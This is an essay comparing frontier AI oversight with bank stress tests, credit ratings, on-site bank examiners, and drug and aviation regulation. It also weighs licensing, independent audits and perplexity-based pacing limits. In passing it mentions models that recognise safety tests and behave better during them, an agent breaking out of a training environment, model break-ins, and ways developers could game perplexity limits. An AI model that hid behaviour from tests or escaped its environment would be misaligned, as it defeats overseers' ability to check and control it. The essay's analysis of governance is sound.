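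The Federal Reserve publishes results for individual banks. Its *Appendix A* shows that Ally Financial's ratio would fall from 10.2% to 7.8%, while its *Accessibility Tables* give a drop of only 0.8 points for American Express. Customers and investors can therefore compare banks on the same test, but readers of system cards can seldom compare AI models this way.

The results normally determine how much capital each bank must hold. According to Particle News, the largest part of the requirement is a 4.5% minimum plus a *stress capital buffer* of at least 2.5%, with a surcharge for the biggest banks. The buffer is based on the projected fall in the bank's capital ratio plus a year of planned dividends. A bank with a projected fall of 3 percentage points and dividends worth half a point would need capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets, before any surcharge, or $12 billion if those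 assets were $150 billion.

The 2026 stress test results did not change banks' capital requirements, according to Emirates 24/7's *What are the Fed’s bank stress tests and what’s new this year?* (2026). The Federal Reserve had voted in February to keep the existing buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider public comments on its models.

A regulator might test an AI developer with a scenario in which a jailbreak that defeats every filter appears online on a holiday weekend. It could measure how long the company takes to notice, how many dangerous answers the model gives in the meantime, and whether staff can withdraw the model. To match the bank test, the regulator would publish each developer's results and require stronger safeguards from those that did badly.

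### Publishing the regulator's models

The Federal Reserve used to disclose much less about how its stress test models work. In December 2024, banking groups sued it, demanding more openness and a say in the process. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed to publish each model's equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations, along with the alternatives staff had considered.

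The board approved the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). They largely match the proposals (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). The public can now comment every year on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. From 2028 the regulator will average each bank's two latest results. It expects this to halve the yearly swings in required capital without much effect on the overall level. If a bank's projected fall grew from 3 to 5 points, its buffer would at first reflect a fall of 4. Averaging therefore reduces noise but also delays the response to a bank that has really become riskier.

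Openness lets outsiders find mistakes in the models, but it also lets banks prepare for the test. A Federal Reserve official acknowledged that banks might adjust their investments to reduce projected losses if they saw the scenarios early, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. Governor Michael Barr, who cast the only vote against the September rules, argued in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026) that public comment on the models would "cause the tests to stagnate", and that the frozen buffers showed this was already happening.

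Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, would stop using stress tests to set capital requirements and use them more flexibly to find weaknesses. All the large banks passed this year, then paid out record sums to shareholders. The passes could mean that the banks are strong or that the test is too easy, and the pass rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

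AI developers face the same problem when models learn the answers to published tests. They could publish a test's design, scoring rules and pass mark but use new questions each time, much as the Federal Reserve publishes its models but changes the hypothetical recession every year.

### Ratings paid for by the issuer

A credit rating is an outside opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. The bond's issuer usually pays for the rating. Before 2008, banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold bonds backed by the pool in layers. The lowest layer took the first losses, so the top one could look very safe even if many of the mortgages were risky. A bank could take the same deal to several rating agencies and hire the one that required the smallest lower layers for a high rating.

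Moody's, one of the largest credit rating agencies, gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. It later downgraded 83% of that year's top-rated mortgage securities, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up.

A hypothetical pool of 100 equal mortgages shows how the ratings could be so wrong. Suppose the top layer loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default, and that defaulted mortgages are worth nothing. If each borrower has a 5% chance of defaulting, independently of the others, the chance of more than 20 defaults is about one in 50 million. Now add a one in 50 chance that house prices fall across the country, raising every borrower's chance of defaulting to 25%. The top layer's chance of a loss becomes about one in 60. The agencies had underestimated how likely mortgages across the country were to default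 together.

Issuers paid the agencies for ratings, which made this mistake harder to correct. An agency that adopted more pessimistic assumptions about house prices would have lost business to one that didn't. Having investors pay instead would also be difficult, because anyone who heard the rating could use it for free, and issuers still pay for most ratings.

AI laws could recreate this arrangement. Illinois will require large developers to hire their own auditors, and the FRONTIER Act would require the largest ones to hire a licensed verification organisation. If developers can choose among several reviewers, the strict ones may lose customers. A regulator could remove much of the pressure to be lenient by assigning the reviewer and setting the fee. Bot Mutiny notes that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment. METR therefore had no fee to lose, but it did depend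 on the company for access.

### Examiners who work inside banks

Regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest US banks year-round. The examiners read internal reports, attend meetings and question staff about new risks. Federal law allows OCC examiners to inspect all of a national bank's affairs and to question its officers under oath. Obstructing an examination is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. If the examiners find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop them, fine the bank or remove its executives.

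Regulators also supervise banks outside formal examinations. Claims Journal's *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (2026) reports that regulators postponed some cybersecurity examinations in May to give banks time to understand what Anthropic's Mythos model could do. In the meantime, examiners stayed in contact with the banks about cybersecurity, and the OCC began its own trial of the model.

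The law also restricts examiners' ties to the banks. For example, a senior examiner who leaves the agency must wait a year before taking a paid job at a bank they were recently in charge of examining.

On-site examiners can still miss a great deal. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan in 2012. The Senate subcommittee found that the bank had omitted important data on the Chief Investment Office from its reports to the agency, and that the OCC had not followed up on breaches of risk limits that the bank did report. Examiners may also find a problem and fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

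### How far embedded evaluators resemble them

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess.

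| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Federal law | A voluntary commitment by the company |
| If the company refuses to cooperate | The regulator can compel it, and obstruction is a crime | METR can object or leave |
| Power over the company | Their agency can issue orders and fines | None |
| What the public learns | Examination reports stay confidential; formal orders are usually public | METR publishes its results, subject to agreed redactions |

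METR's daily work closely resembles that of bank examiners. Both see unfinished projects and can talk to the people working on them, so they may notice problems that never reach a finished report. Gyges rejects the comparison with banks because METR lacks a regulator's power. But METR's arrangement for publication is better for the public, which seldom gets to read what examiners think of a bank.

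Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. Outsiders can detect a lack of access or resources more easily than they can tell whether a company ignored the findings. A company could address this last problem by publishing the evaluators' main recommendations and what it did about each one.

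*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November by Anthropic's chief executive, proposed including embedded evaluators in a law on frontier AI. A legal right of access would prevent a company from ending the arrangement after an unwelcome report. To give evaluators the power of bank examiners, the law would also need to let a public authority act on their findings, for example by ordering a company to suspend a training run.

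## Where AI falls short of these industries, and where the comparison fails

The table compares the four fields on six questions. The entries for drugs and banks describe the United States.

| | Drugs | Aircraft | Banks | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the acceptable limit? | The FDA, case by case | The FAA and EASA, with numbers for equipment failures | Regulators for capital, the bank for most of its models | The developer |
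| Who produces the evidence? | The drug company | The manufacturer | The bank, except in the Federal Reserve's stress test | The developer, with some outside tests |
| Who checks it, and with what access? | FDA reviewers, with data on every trial participant | The regulator, and some of the manufacturer's own staff on its behalf | The bank's validators, and examiners with a legal right to see everything | Outside testers, with whatever access the developer allows |
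| Who can refuse? | The FDA | The FAA or EASA | Regulators, for a few models; they can also order a bank to stop unsafe practices | The developer's leadership |
| What does the public see? | The label, the trial register and, after approval, the FDA's reviews | Little of the safety assessment, but full accident reports | Each large bank's stress test result, but no examination reports | A system card, usually at release |
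| What happens after release? | Companies report serious side effects, and the FDA can withdraw the drug | Investigators publish their findings on accidents, and design changes need a new assessment | Banks compare forecasts with results, and examiners stay on site | Developers monitor use, and most incident reports stay confidential |

AI developers test their own products, as drug companies, aircraft manufacturers and banks do. Unlike those companies, they also set the limit on acceptable risk, choose what outsiders may see and make the final decision on release. Banks come closest, since regulators let them decide on most of their models themselves, but an examiner can ask to see any of them.

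### How AI safety frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the safety frameworks of 12 developers from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, carried out the study and gave firm promises higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider".

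Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and OpenAI was second with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A developer that matched the best of the 12 developers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
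| Identification: finding the dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: risk tolerances and thresholds | 17% | 39% |

The low governance scores seem to be the developers' fault, because at least one developer already does much of what SaferAI looked for and the others could copy it. For example, seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, which banks have had for decades. In risk analysis, even the developers' best practices combined score only 39%, perhaps because some of the methods don't exist yet.

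All 12 developers scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Meta scored highest, at 22%, because it describes the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. None of the developers' frameworks set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed.

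The study has important limits. It scores companies' promises, and their conduct can be better or worse. xAI, for instance, had promised to share its test results but released Grok 4 without a model card. A developer can also earn points for a threshold too high to be useful, because the study checks only whether a framework contains one. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

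Some of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic's is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, but the policy has since reached version 3.4. SaferAI didn't score any drug companies or aircraft manufacturers on the same criteria, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't show how far it is behind them.

### Other comparisons with older industries

Behrens and Özcan found that companies in the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries usually test for conditions defined in advance, rate the risk, and often have to take a specific action in response. Government and independent inspectors check at the start and again later. In AI, Behrens and Özcan found loosely defined conditions and responses, and no law requiring continuous outside checks. This is still mostly true, although the EU can now examine models and Illinois will require yearly compliance audits from 2028.

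*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, compares AI developers' safety frameworks with international standards for managing risk. It finds that developers often don't explain what they mean by risk, why they chose their thresholds, or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. But the standards are often abstract, weren't written with frontier AI in mind, and are updated too slowly for it. Developers have also made a useful contribution by tying thresholds to tests of specific dangerous abilities.

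Researchers disagree about how much AI developers should copy from safety-critical industries. According to Kierans and colleagues, some would apply those industries' controls to AI with only minor changes. Others have found that methods from aviation and medical devices reveal hazards in AI systems, but work only if developers keep monitoring the systems after release. Kierans and colleagues belong to a third group, which would choose a different tool for each kind of harm.

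*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the Oxford group, distinguishes between problems that scientists don't yet know how to solve, problems that arise because AI doesn't fit established methods, and problems that remain because companies haven't applied methods that experts agree on. Developers are most clearly to blame for the third kind. The objections below are mostly about the second kind, and question whether the methods of other industries fit AI at all.

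### A product with no single use

Risk management normally starts with what a product is for, who will use it and under what conditions. The FDA can weigh a painkiller's benefits against its risks because it knows that people with arthritis will take the drug for pain. People use the same language model to write wedding speeches, check contracts and look for security flaws, so nobody can weigh the benefits and risks of every possible use.

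A developer can still use a threat model to assess one harm at a time. It can ask how somebody might use a model to make a biological weapon without listing everything people do with the model. xAI's framework breaks the process of making one into five steps, and Meta's describes a scenario for each catastrophe it covers. Yet most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their models, according to the 2026 Oxford paper. Such a list would be incomplete because the technology has so many uses, but that doesn't justify having no list.

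Businesses can assess their own narrower uses of a model. A hospital that uses a language model to summarise patients' records knows who will read the summaries and what harm a mistake could cause, so it can test for harmful mistakes. Regulators expect much the same of a bank, which should validate a model it has bought.

### Users who mean harm

Critics of the comparison argue that much of the harm from AI comes from deliberate misuse, and that a manufacturer shouldn't be held responsible for what criminals do with its product.

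Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators have to answer for harm caused by third parties if their own security was inadequate. By the same principle, an AI developer would have to show that it had taken reasonable precautions, but it wouldn't be responsible for every crime committed with its model.

Following industry custom may not be enough to show reasonable care. In a 1932 case that Kierans and colleagues discuss, an American tugboat had no working radio receiver and lost its cargo. Tugboats commonly did without one, but the court still found negligence, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. In the frameworks that SaferAI scored, Anthropic and OpenAI similarly reserved the right to consider competitors' practices when deciding whether their own safeguards were adequate. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer had already released an equally dangerous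 model without similar safeguards, its own model would add little risk. That may be true of one release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all.

Liability compensates people only after they are harmed, and US law caps the nuclear industry's liability at the insurance available to it. An AI developer couldn't pay for the damage from a pandemic either, so the threat of a lawsuit can't replace precautions.

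### No failure statistics

AI has no statistics on catastrophes like the accident rates behind aviation's limits, so any estimate of their probability depends heavily on judgement.

But a developer doesn't need an accident record to decide how much risk it would accept, because that is a decision about values. The missing statistics only make it hard to show that the actual risk is below the limit, so they don't excuse the developers' low scores on risk tolerance.

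Like aircraft engineers, developers can also measure how well parts of the system work, including how often a filter misses a harmful request, how often a monitor notices a planted violation, and how long staff take to respond. Near misses, such as the three break-ins by Anthropic's models, also provide statistics, which would be more useful if companies pooled them.

Stelling and colleagues argue that the lack of a record is a reason for more preparation. The aviation industry could learn from crashes because each one left the rest of the world intact. AI developers might not have that chance after an engineered pandemic. But the objection still holds for the chance that a model has hidden aims and acts on them, because there are no parts whose failure rates a developer could measure and combine.

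### Models that change within weeks

The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug in about ten months and a priority review in about six. A developer that replaced its model every 69 days, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.1, would release four successors during a standard review and two during a priority one.

Regulators can build on earlier reviews instead of starting over each time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests reviewing things that change slowly, such as a company's governance and safety culture, at intervals, and reviewing new releases and serious incidents as they occur. Automated checks would monitor details that change quickly, such as the settings of the software around a model. Reviewers would list the assumptions behind each finding, which would lapse when any of them stopped being true. For example, a reviewer might write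 that a conclusion holds only while the biology filters cover every route to the model. Such a finding would have lapsed on the day the filters stopped running at Anthropic's human-feedback vendors.

The speed of releases is also partly a business decision. The technology did not require Anthropic to replace the model after 69 days, and a developer whose assessments go out of date too quickly can release new models less often.

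### Products that behave differently in a test

A language model may recognise a safety test and behave better than usual during it, which a drug in a clinical trial can't do. The closest precedent is Volkswagen's emissions fraud. The company programmed its diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and to run their pollution controls fully only during those tests. Researchers found higher emissions when they measured the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads, and US regulators exposed the scheme in 2015.

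AI developers can apply the same remedy by studying models in ordinary work, as OpenAI did when it replayed its employees' tasks. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deception into software, so investigators could find the code and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. During training, a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and investigators could not trace that ability to a line of code.

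This objection weakens every conclusion that depends on a model's good behaviour before release. It also strengthens the case for monitoring and incident reports, because a model that hides bad behaviour in tests may show it in use.

### Publication that helps attackers

Some details of an AI risk assessment would help an attacker, whereas a medical journal can publish the results of a painkiller trial without putting anyone at risk.

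This is a good argument against publishing those details, but not against letting an outsider read them. Drug applications, aircraft safety assessments and bank examinations also stay mostly confidential. In those fields, a competent regulator protects the public because it has read the full evidence and can act on it. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

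### Delay and the advantage of large firms

Requiring approval would delay useful models as well as dangerous ones. Hospitals would wait longer for better diagnostic tools, and security teams would wait longer for help finding flaws. Regulators may also be too cautious, because the public blames them when a product they approved causes harm but seldom notices the people who went without a product while its approval was delayed.

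A fixed cost also takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $10 million review would cost 0.1% of yearly revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $100 million. California and New York impose their fuller duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million, which protects small companies but also exempts any that have a dangerous model. A regulator could avoid this by deciding who needs a review based on the model's abilities and setting the fee based on the company's revenue.

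Developers can reduce the harm from delay by giving vetted users early access. OpenAI, for example, planned to open Astra's stronger cyber abilities to defenders first. The objection about delay is still a strong one against any system that holds up every release for months, but it is weak against a duty to report incidents or to state a pass mark in advance, which would take days of work at most.

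### Which practices survive

| Practice | Does it work for AI models? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State the acceptable risk and the pass marks before testing | Yes | It needs no accident record and causes hardly any delay |
| Register tests with an outside body before running them | Yes | The body can keep dangerous details private |
| Give reviewers the full evidence, with a legal right to it | Yes | The evidence can stay confidential, and reviewers can concentrate on what has changed |
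| Report incidents to an investigator who publishes the findings | Yes | It doesn't depend on how a model behaves in tests |
| Compare forecasts with outcomes | For frequent events | Catastrophes are too rare to check a forecast against |
| Require approval before release | In a modified form | It needs short deadlines and a standard for sufficient evidence |
| Approve one stated use | Only for products built on a model | A general model has too many uses |
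| Prove that a catastrophe is rarer than a set number | No | Attackers adapt, and nobody can show that the safeguards fail independently |

Developers could adopt much of this without a law. For instance, each could publish its pass marks before the next round of tests and give an outside body a list of the tests it plans to run. But a legal right of access and an investigator with a duty to publish would need legislation.

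### Licensing on the model of drug approval

Under a licensing system, a developer could release a frontier model only after a government agency had accepted its evidence. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell concluded that simply copying drug approval would fit AI badly. They thought that a regulator would struggle to define the product, that many companies besides the developer help build and use an AI system, and that the harms are deeply uncertain and could spread. They also thought that better tests and experience with other rules could remove some of these difficulties.

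When nobody can tell whether a model is safe enough, its developer may now release it, but under licensing would have to wait. The main difficulty with licensing is that no standard exists for what counts as sufficient evidence for claims such as "the model has no hidden aims". Without one, the licensing agency would have to approve or refuse models largely on its own judgement.

A lighter version could copy the rule for a drug's first trial in people, which may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects. OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, and released it 27 days later. If the company had notified a regulator that day in August, a 30-day rule would have delayed the release by three days. But much of the evidence on Astra didn't exist yet, so a sensible rule would start the 30 days when the regulator receives the main results. That would have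 delayed the release longer, perhaps by several weeks.

### Independent auditing

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent experts with access to confidential information check developers' safety claims and practices. They define four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential material and examine the whole company, including its internal use of models. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels aren't feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second soon for the most advanced.

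Most of the paper's safeguards for auditors' independence address problems that credit ratings had. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing firms and AI companies. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

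Support for audits is fairly broad. Illinois has already written compliance audits into law, and the FRONTIER Act would add assessments of safety itself. But several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from more demand for audits. The paper also warns that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". Japan's nuclear industry had formal compliance procedures before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, but critical safety problems persisted despite them, according to research that Kierans and colleagues cite.

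### Quantified risk models

SaferAI proposes that developers state a risk tolerance as a probability and a severity of harm, then use a model of how the harm could happen to show that the risk stays below that tolerance. NVIDIA's framework already multiplies scores for likelihood, severity and observability, but it doesn't seem to connect the scores to specific scenarios.

Some developers doubt that the science is ready. Cohere left nuclear risks and self-replicating models out of its framework because it considered studies of them too immature. Google DeepMind set no criteria for how much misalignment risk to accept, because it regards its thresholds for that risk as exploratory.

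Suppose a developer estimates the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by multiplying three factors, and gets one in 10,000. Each factor could be ten times higher or lower, and the errors are independent. The combined uncertainty is then a factor of 10 to the power of √3, or about 54, so the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from one in 540,000 to one in 185. If the developer's limit was one in 1,000, it couldn't tell whether it had met it. To be reasonably sure, it would have to bring its central estimate down to about one in 54,000.

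Such a model is still useful for comparing decisions. If a new filter halves one factor, it halves the estimated risk, however uncertain the other two are. Outsiders can also use the model to find which factor they disagree about, which they can't do with a rating of "low". But a company could make a guess look like a measurement by presenting the central estimate without the range.

### Limits agreed among developers

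In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that developers had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going "at maximum speed for much longer". He wanted voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce, according to Mink in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*. On 30 November, the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve.

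OpenAI wants to measure ability partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, taken before the later stages of training. A perplexity of eight means the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options. More capable models generally have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a value that developers promise not to go below.

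OpenAI argues that shared limits would keep careful developers from falling behind. In September it paused work on its strongest models because an agent had broken out of a training environment, which it says had "a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

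In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes later in training and can add a great deal of ability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. A limit on perplexity would also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

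In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how fast AI would still progress under such a limit. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). At that rate, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months (16 to 34 months across the interval). Ivanov doubts that the result transfers directly to the leading closed models. Their developers would also put more effort into the remaining methods under a limit, so the slowdown could be smaller.

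The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, supports limiting pre-training perplexity, but with reservations. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show how a developer could cheat. A model that never writes the letter Z gives any text containing one a probability of zero, so its perplexity on that text is infinite. The model would pass every limit and still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick, but probably not every subtler one. Developers could also keep discovering better training methods without using them, then make a sudden jump once the limit loosened. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would help if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because even a temporary slowdown gives people more time to work on safety.

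Perplexity measures a model's ability to predict text, so a limit on it would restrict the hazard without showing how much risk remains. Such a limit would be easier to check than a claim that risk is low, because an outside body could run every developer's models on the same hidden text. But unless somebody has the power to act on the result, developers would still decide for themselves whether to stop.
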